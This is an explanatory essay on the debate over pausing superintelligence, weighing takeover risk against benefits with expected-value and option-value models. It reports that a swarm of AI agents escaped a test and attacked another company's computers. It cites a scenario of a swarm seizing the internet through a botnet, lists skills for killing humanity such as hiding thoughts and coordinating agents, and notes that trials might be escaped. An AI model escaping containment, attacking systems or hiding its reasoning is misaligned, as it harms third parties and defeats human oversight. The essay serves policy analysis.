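# Irreversible catastrophe and the promised benefits of AI: the argument for waiting and its critics

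## The risk, the benefits and the proposal to wait

Since 2023 researchers, campaigners and, more recently, members of the US Congress have urged AI companies to stop or delay building systems more capable than people. Many of them accept that such systems could do a great deal of good. They argue that waiting unnecessarily would delay the benefits, but that if the companies go ahead and lose control of what they have built, the benefits may never arrive and nobody may be in a position to try again. Critics dispute how likely that disaster is and how much would be lost by waiting. They also doubt that waiting would make the world any safer.

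The dispute is about general AI, which can do most kinds of intellectual work, and especially superintelligence, which would greatly exceed the best humans at nearly all such work. Narrow systems, such as a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, are mostly not at issue. Some people building general AI think superintelligence is close. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people could lose control.

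### Existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. In the debate over AI, the second usually means a permanent loss of human control. In that case people go on living, perhaps comfortably, but AI systems determine what happens on Earth and no later generation can change that.

Societies have recovered from enormous disasters. The plague of 1347–1351 killed between a third and a half of Europe's people, and the population took roughly two centuries to return to its earlier size. Much of urban Germany and Japan lay in ruins in 1945, but a generation later both countries were among the leading industrial economies. The loss was final for the dead, but the survivors had land, skills and books, and they could decide what to do next. Such a recovery would be impossible after extinction, which leaves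 no survivors, or after a permanent loss of control, which leaves survivors unable to decide what happens next.

The size of a disaster does not determine whether it is existential. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) after a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be serious damage, but economies have absorbed losses of that size before. It would become an existential catastrophe only if nobody could ever get the machines back, or if the swarm used them to do something worse.

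The worry that a catastrophe would be permanent starts from alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. No one has shown how to do this for systems more capable than their makers. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, could widen the gap quickly, and Amodei writes that it is starting to happen across the industry. In *Stop!*, a plea to the developers, Geoff Ralston (2026) explains the permanence by comparing people with chimpanzees. Humans dominate the planet because they are cleverer than other animals, and nobody expects the chimpanzees to organise and take it back. Ralston thinks people would be in the chimpanzees' position with a superintelligence, which would be even harder to oppose because software can multiply into millions of copies. The comparison makes the fear easy to grasp,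 but it does not show that a superintelligent system would want to take control, and Ralston concedes that nobody knows whether one would.

### What the builders promise

Amodei also wrote one of the most detailed accounts of the benefits that waiting would postpone. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what he calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it could do in its first five to ten years.

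His main prediction is that it would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into that period. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year that opens up a whole field, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that a shortage of skill limits their number. Many could also have been made earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that they could edit genes with it. Amodei guesses that far more talent could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. He does not expect a hundredfold rise, because cells grow and animals age at their own speed and some experiments must wait for the results of others.

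The benefits he derives from this include the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. People who lived that long might see lifespans extended further, so that most people alive today could live as long as they want, though he says there is no guarantee that biology permits this.

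Amodei is less confident about economic growth. Income per head is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in the developing world, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in five to ten years. At that rate, $2,000 would grow to about $5,000 after five years and about $12,400 after ten, and only the second figure is near China's level.

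Amodei, who heads a company that sells AI, calls these predictions guesses about a world in which everything goes right, and he mentions the danger of sounding like a propagandist. He also sees no strong reason to think that AI will by its nature favour peace or democracy. But even if powerful AI saved only a tenth of the lives he hopes for, a delay of several years would mean many deaths that it could have prevented.

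Supporters of waiting answer that many of the benefits do not require superintelligence. Ralston would put the money into specialised systems such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Part of the disagreement is about what AI would contribute to medicine. Amodei has in mind a virtual biologist that designs and directs experiments and invents new methods, not just a tool for analysing data. It is hard to see how narrow tools would replace that. A halt to general AI would leave the narrow tools in place but postpone whatever only the virtual biologist could do.

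### Pauses, bans and slowdowns

A pause halts the development of more capable general AI, either for a fixed time or until some condition holds. A ban halts it permanently, and a slowdown lets it continue at a lower speed. People use these words loosely. In December 2026, Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* described Anthropic as halting the development of its most advanced models. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company had announced a modest slowdown, a delay of at least six weeks before it began training its next model.

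In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, made the best-known request for a fixed-length pause. Its open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it, but Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* notes. No industry-wide pause followed.

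Later campaigns have mostly asked for an open-ended pause. PauseAI, a grassroots movement that began in 2023, wants an international treaty to stop developers from training the most powerful general systems until they can show that the systems are safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has studied the dangers of superintelligence for two decades, also seeks a treaty. Under its proposal, the United States, China and other countries would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model and track the specialised chips used for training.

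The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence, but it is a pause in the sense used here because it would last only until there is broad scientific agreement on superintelligence's safety and strong public support. It covers superintelligence alone. *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (The Nation Thailand, 2025) reports that more than 800 public figures had signed the statement by its release on 22 October 2025. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed, said it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). How much the statement would stop depends on where superintelligence begins. The announcement sets the threshold at AI that can outperform all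 humans at most cognitive tasks, which is lower than many people would expect, and Amodei's country of geniuses would come close to meeting it.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that violators could in some cases face up to 20 years in prison, and that the bill has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

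Employees of AI companies have tended to ask for less. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a request for help building the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* compares the request to asking for working brakes.

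Amodei signed that statement and went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes a slowdown in three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with an employee's access, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He says he does not want to halt training. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability.

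The proposals have since grown stronger. In a sequel on 30 November 2026, Amodei asked Congress to let the US government temporarily halt the development of a model that has become too powerful to contain easily. *‘Beyond our control’*, in The Business Times, reports that he also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest model to help train later ones. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. In early December, Sanders told the Senate that the experts' fears might prove misplaced but that he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He plans to reintroduce his bill in January 2027.

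Amodei (2026) does not accept that argument, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this leaves open whether Amodei would want a pause that every relevant country joined. The reason about authoritarian states counts against a pause that only some countries observe. If Amodei would also oppose a pause that all of them observed, his case rests on the other two reasons, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why he is confident about safety. The complaint is fair, since people can reject a pause because it would fail or because they would not want it even if it worked, and the two objections call for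 different replies.

### Weighing the outcomes

Both sides often reason in terms of expected value. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a driver can choose between a motorway, which takes 30 minutes on nine days out of ten and 90 minutes on the tenth, when there is a jam, and a back road that always takes 40. The expected time on the motorway is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 90 = 36 minutes, so it is faster on average. Now suppose a jam would make the driver miss a plane, which the driver considers as bad as a 300-minute drive. The sum becomes 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 300 = 57. The back road is now the better choice because a jam would be worse, even though it is no more likely.

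How bad the worst outcome of AI would be depends partly on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, the only interests that count are those of people who exist now or who will exist whatever anyone chooses, while on an impersonal view the lives of possible future people matter as well. Extinction would end about eight billion lives, and on the impersonal view the loss would also include all the lives that might have followed, which could be vastly more numerous.

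Critics often raise three objections to the argument for waiting. Some call it a new form of Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes belief in God the better bet. They say that multiplying a speculative probability by a boundless loss could justify almost anything. Others say that the argument ignores the dangers advanced AI could reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The third objection is that waiting could delay treatments that would save lives. About 60 million people die every year, and the medicine that Amodei describes might have saved some of them had it come in time.

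## The case that a catastrophe would cancel every benefit

Many people who want to stop work on superintelligence would like it to exist one day. In the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares say they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. Yudkowsky spent several years hoping to build such AI as fast as possible, before he recognized that alignment would not happen automatically.

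When people point to AI's benefits, advocates of waiting answer that "rushing ahead destroys those benefits". They call "now or never" a false dichotomy, because humanity could take the time to do the job properly and have the benefits later.

This argument corrects a mistake. People who treat a pause as the end of AI medicine count against it every life that AI medicine could ever save, but the harm of a temporary pause is only what people lose by waiting. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, consider only two options: rushing ahead and killing everyone, or going slowly and doing it right. Someone who thinks that building superintelligence soon would probably go well faces a harder choice, because on that view going ahead has a good chance of bringing the benefits early.

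### Ten buttons and a coin flip

Kim Dae-shik, a professor at the South Korean university KAIST, made the case with an example in a newspaper column of September 2026. He describes two identical buttons, one of which pays 1 trillion won, about $746 million, while the other kills whoever presses it. Kim thinks most people would walk away. He then imagines ten buttons, where nine pay the money and one kills every human on Earth, and says that no rational person would press any of them. The benefits he expects from AI are almost limitless energy from nuclear fusion, enormous economic growth, cures for diseases such as cancer, and the reversal of ageing.

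The example persuades partly because the prize is so small. One person gets the money and eight billion people bear the risk, whereas everyone could benefit if AI brought cheap energy and a cure for cancer. Pressing a button has negative expected value only if extinction is more than nine times as bad as the prize is good. That is easy to believe when the prize is one person's fortune. It may also be true of AI, but that claim needs an argument. So does the view that people should refuse even a favourable bet if it risks extinction.

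A player who walks away from Kim's desk never gets the money, but Kim ends by asking whether humanity should stop "even briefly". A better model of a pause would let the player come back in five years, after engineers had studied the wiring and made some of the deadly buttons safe. Whether to wait would then depend on how much safer the engineers could make the desk and how badly the player needed the money now.

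Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the nonprofit research organisation Resolution and formerly at the UK AI Security Institute, gives a reason to stop before anyone knows how dangerous smarter-than-human AI is. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that such AI kills everyone at about 50%. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of his essay, lists the four skills he thinks an AI system would need to do it: hacking, persuading people, hiding its thoughts from them, and coordinating many agents. He considers these very close to what AI companies already train for.

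Irving chose 50%, a figure he does not claim is precise, because researchers have not settled several of the most basic questions about AI's future and safety. He expects them to settle these only when it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now. In 2023, Otto Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory, and Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, made the related point that people usually solve hard problems by trial and error, but the first trial of an uncontrolled superintelligence could be disastrous. A pause would also keep the choice open until people know more, which has a value of its own.

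But unsettled questions do not by themselves favour a pause. Researchers who disagree about whether superintelligence would be safe may also disagree about whether a pause would make it safer. Irving's conclusion follows if an unnecessary pause does much less harm than a fatal launch. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks it obviously does, and calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" next to those of underregulation. Whether she is right depends on the size of the losses and on what a pause would change.

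### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky and Soares, Kim and Irving stress different points, but the argument they share needs four premises:

1. An existential catastrophe would rule out all the later benefits of AI.
2. The benefits would still be available after a delay.
3. A delay would lower the catastrophe probability.
4. The delay would cost little compared with what it protects.

If all four hold, people should wait.

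**A catastrophe would rule out later benefits.** This is plainly true of extinction. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that a future in space, which extinction would prevent, could hold more than 10<sup>23</sup> people. The premise is less clearly true of a permanent loss of control, because the survivors might still have excellent medicine.

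A catastrophe would not cancel benefits that people had already enjoyed. If AI cured a child of leukaemia in 2029 and killed everyone in 2035, the child would still have had six more years. By the same reasoning, a delay has value even if it doesn't prevent the catastrophe. In *Guys I might be an e/acc*, an online discussion named after the movement to speed up technology, one commenter imagines a pause that only postpones a certain extinction by ten years. About 600 million people would die of other causes in that time. The commenter would still choose the pause, because humanity would gain some 80 billion years of life. The years before a catastrophe therefore count both for going ahead, which may bring some cures sooner, and for waiting, which gives everyone more ordinary life before the danger arrives.

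**The benefits would still be available after a pause.** A cancer treatment that works in 2030 should also work in 2040. Several proposals for a pause include an end date or condition. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. Barten and Meindertsma would let development continue once regulators were convinced that a model would not lead to a takeover. But they would also require a decisive solution to alignment and answers to other problems, such as how to combine different societies' values. Nobody has solved that last problem in centuries of politics, so a pause on those terms might never end.

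People who died during the delay would not benefit from treatments developed after it. Some critics also doubt that AI development would recover from a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) expects a pause to scare off investors and cause a long slump. Grace, however, thinks humanity is unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting development.

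**A delay would lower the risk.** Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the 2040 plan, told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence raises. Irving's organisation, Resolution, is already doing some of the work that a pause would leave time for. Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving for the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026, describes its programme as a set of bets on neglected lines of research.

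Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, thinks the speed of development matters a great deal. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the odds of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better, and thinks they should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down sharply later. These are informed judgements, but nobody has measured how much risk an extra year removes, and the year would help only if people used it to reduce the risk.

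Supporters of waiting argue that a delay would sacrifice little because most of today's AI would stay in use. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do now. She thinks existing models alone could still transform science and medicine. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written for Mint by members of a research group, proposes building this arrangement into the hardware. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more while countries kept the economic benefits of running AI.

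Soares, like Ralston, would keep narrow systems for uses such as cancer research, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*. Yudkowsky and Soares also place hope in gene therapy and cancer vaccines, and they suggest preserving the brains of people who die before a cure arrives. Nobody has revived a preserved human brain, so preservation does little today to reduce the harm of a delay. Ralston admits that stopping may hurt the economy in the short term.

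Words like "lower" and "little" are too vague to complete the argument. Even a small loss from waiting would not be worthwhile if the delay removed almost no risk, though a large loss could be if it removed a great deal.

### What the benefits weigh before the decision

At least in the case of extinction, a catastrophe would make any benefits that had not yet arrived worthless. It does not follow that those benefits should have no influence on the decision to risk a catastrophe, because people must decide before they know the outcome. A 10% chance of catastrophe still leaves a 90% chance of getting the benefits.

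People often have to weigh a benefit against a risk that would cancel it. A fatal crash would cancel whatever a driver hoped to do on arrival, but the purpose of the trip still matters in deciding whether to go. A parent may drive over an icy pass to get a sick child to hospital but refuse to do it for a dinner party, even though a crash would be just as bad and just as likely on either trip.

Advocates of a halt often ask whether it would be wildly irresponsible to expose the whole species to even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) replies that sound policy has to weigh the benefits alongside the risks. This shows that the size of the risk cannot settle the matter alone, though it does not show that the one-in-ten chance is worth taking.

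Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence built soon would almost certainly kill everyone. If the chance of success is close to zero, so is the expected value of the benefits, so their claim that rushing "destroys those benefits" is almost literally correct, and they do not need the bad inference to support it. A reader who puts the risk at 10% cannot make the same claim, because on that estimate rushing destroys a tenth of the benefits on average and delivers the rest.

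### When waiting is worth it

Comparing the two choices takes five quantities. Let *p* be the catastrophe probability if companies build superintelligence now, and *q* the probability if they build it after waiting. Take today's world as zero. Success is worth *B*, a catastrophe costs *L*, and the delay itself costs *c*, which covers the people who die before the new treatments arrive, lost income and everything else that people give up by waiting. The expected values are:

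- build now: (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*
- wait, then build: (1 − *q*)*B* − *qL* − *c*

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves (*p* − *q*)*B* + (*p* − *q*)*L* − *c*. Waiting therefore has the higher expected value when

(*p* − *q*)(*B* + *L*) > *c*.

If waiting lowers the risk from 10% to 8%, it turns a catastrophe into a success in two cases out of a hundred. In each of those cases humanity both avoids the loss *L* and gains the benefits *B*, so the two are added together. If survivors of a lost struggle for control lived as well as people do today, *L* would be zero, but waiting would still make humanity more likely to gain *B*.

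A starting risk of 10% is close to figures that well-known researchers have given publicly. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economics writer Tim Harford (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford also reports much lower numbers from a project that uses AI systems as forecasters, which put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

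None of these figures is exactly *p*, because *p* is conditional on someone building superintelligence. If a researcher puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone within ten years at 10%, and the chance that anyone builds it by then at 50%, that researcher's *p* is 20%.

Now let *p* be 10% and *q* 8%, and suppose that a catastrophe would be as bad as success would be good, so that *L* equals *B*. Building now is worth 0.9*B* − 0.1*B* = 0.80*B*. Waiting is worth 0.92*B* − 0.08*B* = 0.84*B*, minus the loss from delay. If that loss is 1% of *B*, waiting is worth 0.83*B* and is the better choice. If it is 5%, waiting is worth 0.79*B* and is the worse choice. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a pause if one puts the loss from delay below 4% of *B* and the other puts it above.

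The starting risk matters less than the reduction. Going from 50% to 48% is worth as much as going from 10% to 8%. But a high starting risk leaves more room for improvement. If waiting removes a fifth of the risk, it lowers a 10% risk by two percentage points and Irving's 50% by ten. With *L* equal to *B*, someone who starts at 50% should accept a delay that forfeits up to 20% of the benefits. If waiting made AI more dangerous, *q* would be higher than *p*, and delay would be a mistake even if it forfeited none of the benefits.

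The rule compares building now with building later. Deciding whether to build at all requires a further calculation. If *L* equals *B*, building at a 50% risk has an expected value of zero, the same as never building. Above 50%, never building would be better than building now, and also better than building later unless waiting brought the risk below 50%.

### Shapira's calculation

In *Pausing AI is positive expected value*, Liron Shapira, a supporter of PauseAI, tries to show that hardly any reasonable numbers count against a pause. He compares superintelligence arriving in 2034 with superintelligence arriving in 2100. For 2034 he assumes a 50% chance that it goes well, which is much higher than his own estimate but one he hopes optimists will accept. For 2100 he raises the chance to 70%, because safety research would have had time to catch up.

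Shapira values everything in dollars, relative to a future in which AI never exceeds human intelligence. Success in 2034 is worth $10<sup>26</sup>, roughly the yearly output of a trillion Earths. A catastrophe costs $10<sup>18</sup>, because it wipes out a trillion future lives worth a million dollars each. He subtracts $10<sup>24</sup>, or 1%, from the value of success in 2100 for the billions of deaths and other suffering that 66 more years would bring. The expected value is then about $5 × 10<sup>25</sup> for 2034 and $7 × 10<sup>25</sup> for 2100, which clearly favors waiting.

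The catastrophe's direct harm hardly affects the result, because the prize is a hundred million times larger. Shapira is in effect comparing a 50% chance of the whole prize with a 70% chance of 99% of it. On these figures, waiting would still be better if 66 years of research raised the chance of success only from 50% to 51%. If research raised it to the original 70%, waiting would be better unless the delay reduced the prize by more than about 29%.

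Shapira addresses his argument to anyone who puts the risk at 5% or more, and suggests that they allow for the delay by adding at least 20% to their own chance of success. Someone who puts the risk at 5% cannot do this, because their chance of success is already 95%. Waiting until 2100 can remove at most five percentage points of risk, and with his 1% penalty for delay, it is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk to about 4% or less. If 66 years of work cut it only to 4.5%, building in 2034 would be slightly better. Reasonable numbers can therefore reverse his conclusion, but only if the starting risk is low or safety work makes little progress.

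Shapira's estimate of the loss from delay is even more open to dispute. He can put 66 years of illness and death at 1% of the prize because he counts the whole long future. Most adults alive today would be dead by 2100. If only their interests counted, the delay would use up nearly the whole prize, and a 70% chance of what was left would be worth far less than a 50% chance of all of it. They would lose much less from a pause of five or ten years, but his calculation does not cover a pause that short.

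A reader of Shapira's post objects that if AI agents with aims of their own replaced humanity and spread through the universe, their existence might be worth something, perhaps a great deal. On that view, a catastrophe would not cancel most of the value of the future, and there would be less reason to wait. Shapira accepts that his conclusion would change for anyone who considers such an outcome good. Most people would not, and the argument for waiting depends on their being right.

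### Why larger benefits can favour waiting

Larger benefits from AI can strengthen the case for waiting, although critics of a pause often describe them as if they always weakened it. In the rule, *B* is on the same side as the reduction in risk, so if the cost of delay stays fixed, a larger *B* makes waiting more attractive because there is more to lose in a catastrophe.

Larger benefits can increase the loss from delay, depending on why they are larger. Suppose success would bring benefits every year until some fixed date, and a delay would lose the first few years of them. The delay loses more if each year's benefits are larger, but not if the benefits only last longer. In the following examples, waiting cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, and a catastrophe causes a loss of 100 units.

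| Benefits of success | Delay | Cost of delay | Gain from lower risk | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit a year for 100 years | 5 years | 5 | 4 | Build now |
| 1 unit a year for 300 years | 5 years | 5 | 8 | Wait |
| 1 unit a year for 100 years | 3 years | 3 | 4 | Wait |
| 3 units a year for 100 years | 3 years | 9 | 8 | Build now |

Both changes triple the benefits, from 100 units to 300, but one favors waiting and the other favors proceeding. The benefits Shapira describes are long-lasting, and he is right that making them larger would not hurt his case. For a patient who needs one of Amodei's cures within the next few years, a better cure makes each year of delay more harmful.

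## Why an irreversible choice calls for more caution

Delaying superintelligence can be worthwhile even if the delay makes it no safer, because people may learn in the meantime that they should not build it. Economists call the value of being able to learn before deciding "option value." People who compare building superintelligence now with building it later usually leave this out, because they assume someone will eventually build it and ask only how much safer a delay would make it. Lawyers and philosophers have a different reason for caution, the precautionary principle, which can apply even when nobody expects to learn anything.

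### Option value

The idea comes from a problem about wild land. People who leave a valley alone this year can still dam it next year, but they cannot restore it once it is flooded. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that if people may later learn more about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. The French economist Claude Henry reached the same conclusion that year. This value does not depend on a dislike of risk, so even someone who cares only about averages should count it. According to the OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis, the extra value requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn.

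Suppose AI is either safe or carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, and each is equally likely. Success is worth 100, a catastrophe −300, and not building 0. Building is then worth 100 if AI is safe and 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −60 if it is dangerous. Someone who must decide today should build, because the average value of building is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20, which is better than 0.

Now suppose that a few years of research would reveal which kind of AI it is. People would build the safe kind and get 100, or refuse the dangerous kind and get 0. The research would help them avoid the dangerous kind without making it any safer. The average is 50, which is 30 more than building now, so waiting is better as long as the delay itself loses less than 30.

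If a catastrophe is less bad, at −100, building dangerous AI is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, so people should build the AI no matter what the research reveals. They get an average of 60 with or without the research, so the option value is zero.

| Value of a catastrophe | Building if AI is dangerous | Best choice today | Learning first | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 20 | Build (60) | 60 | 0 |
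| −150 | 0 | Build (50) | 50 | 0 |
| −300 | −60 | Build (20) | 50 | 30 |
| −500 | −140 | Do not build (0) | 50 | 50 |

Waiting therefore has option value only if it brings information that could change the choice. In the last row, people would refuse to build today, and learning is valuable because it might lead them to build after all. So option value also counts against a permanent ban, which would stop people from building even if the news were good.

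Real research would sometimes be wrong. If it identified the right kind of AI 80% of the time, learning first would be worth 34 in the −300 case, and the option value would fall from 30 to 14. If it were right less than 62.5% of the time, the option value would be zero, because people should then build even after a warning. Expecting researchers to "know more" in five years is therefore not enough to justify waiting unless their findings would be accurate enough to change the decision.

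People who are already nearly sure whether AI is safe also have little to gain from finding out, so option value matters most to the undecided. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that AI is safe should give up at most 6 to find out, and someone who puts that chance at 5% should give up at most 5. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly sure of disaster, so they have to base their case for waiting mainly on the hope that research will make AI safe.

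A chance to decide later counts as an option only if the holder has a credible right to act later, a limit on losses in the meantime, and a real decision to make at the end. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies should adopt AI, repeats this warning from earlier research on investment. The Future of Life Institute's six-month pause would have involved a real decision only if someone had been ready to extend it on bad news. A pause that is likely to become permanent also fails this requirement, because nobody could act on good news.

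The theory is also simplest for all-or-nothing choices, but AI companies can build a little more or a little less. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of his conclusions needed changing once a developer could choose any level in between. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the argument for holding back can fail altogether if people are very unwilling to let their consumption vary from year to year. Because of these exceptions, the fact that a choice is irreversible isn't enough to show that we should do less of it now.

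### Learning by waiting and learning by building

Irving expects researchers to settle the basic questions about AI only when it is too late to change course. If that is because the answers come from building more capable systems, a pause would not supply them and so would have little option value. Recent economic models of AI reach opposite conclusions largely because they assume that the information comes from different sources.

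Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a new technology's risk over time. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. A disaster would do damage in every sector that has switched, and some of those sectors could not switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, so society should adopt the technology gradually, starting where the damage would be smallest.

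In their worked example, the chance of an eventual disaster is 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the economists wanted to include lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. It does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back. By their formula, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

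Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster progress in a technology can call for slower adoption, odd as that seems. The damage grows with the technology's power, so faster progress means a worse disaster. Faster progress also moves more of the total benefit into the distant future, where a few years' delay now makes little difference, as in Shapira's calculation. Both reasons hold only if the damage is larger than what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster progress calls for faster adoption.

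Several of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions favour delay. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so society loses nothing by waiting at first. By their formula, no sector should switch for about 18 years in the slower case, or about nine in the faster one. They also assume that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. That is reasonable for disinformation, which people can study on a small scale, but much less so for superintelligence, because a year without disaster is no evidence of safety if nobody has built one. The model's disaster is also not an existential catastrophe, since half the sectors return to the old technology and carry on. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat the results with caution.

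Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that regulators discover harms only when people use AI in the real world. Faster adoption is then generally better, because the harms come to light sooner and regulators can react. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* describes this as the precautionary argument "turned on its head". The reversal depends on someone being able to react once the harm appears. The makers of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice can correct or withdraw it, but nobody can respond to a harm that kills everyone or leaves the survivors unable to act.

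A sensible policy would try to learn both from scaling up a technology and from the passage of time. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns in both ways and can stop at any level but can never go back down. In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), they explain why they treat research as irreversible: "once we have learnt to build bombs, we will always know how to." On this view, a lab can take an irreversible step just by discovering how to build something dangerous, even if no catastrophe follows.

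In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the firm also bears too little of the harm it might do, or captures too much of the gain, so it is more eager to go ahead than society should be. They prove that a regulator who does not know what the firm knows gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the technology may advance in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives. A firm that chooses to go slower than the cap is preserving the chance to stop, which society values at least as much as the firm does. The proof does not show where to set the cap for AI, but it gives a reason, based on option value, to prefer a slowdown that responds to evidence over a halt of fixed length.

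Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 request for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems did no significant harm and building them taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They are right that a pause in 2023 would have delayed a lot of useful knowledge. But a good outcome is weak evidence that a risk was worth taking, just as overtaking on a blind bend and meeting nobody shows only that the road was clear that time.

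Testing is an obvious compromise. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether an AI system can go straight to the public or needs a restricted trial, and then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. This procedure follows the worked example, with the trial supplying the information, but it depends on the trial being reversible. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, and if a superintelligent system could escape from its trial, running the trial would itself be irreversible.

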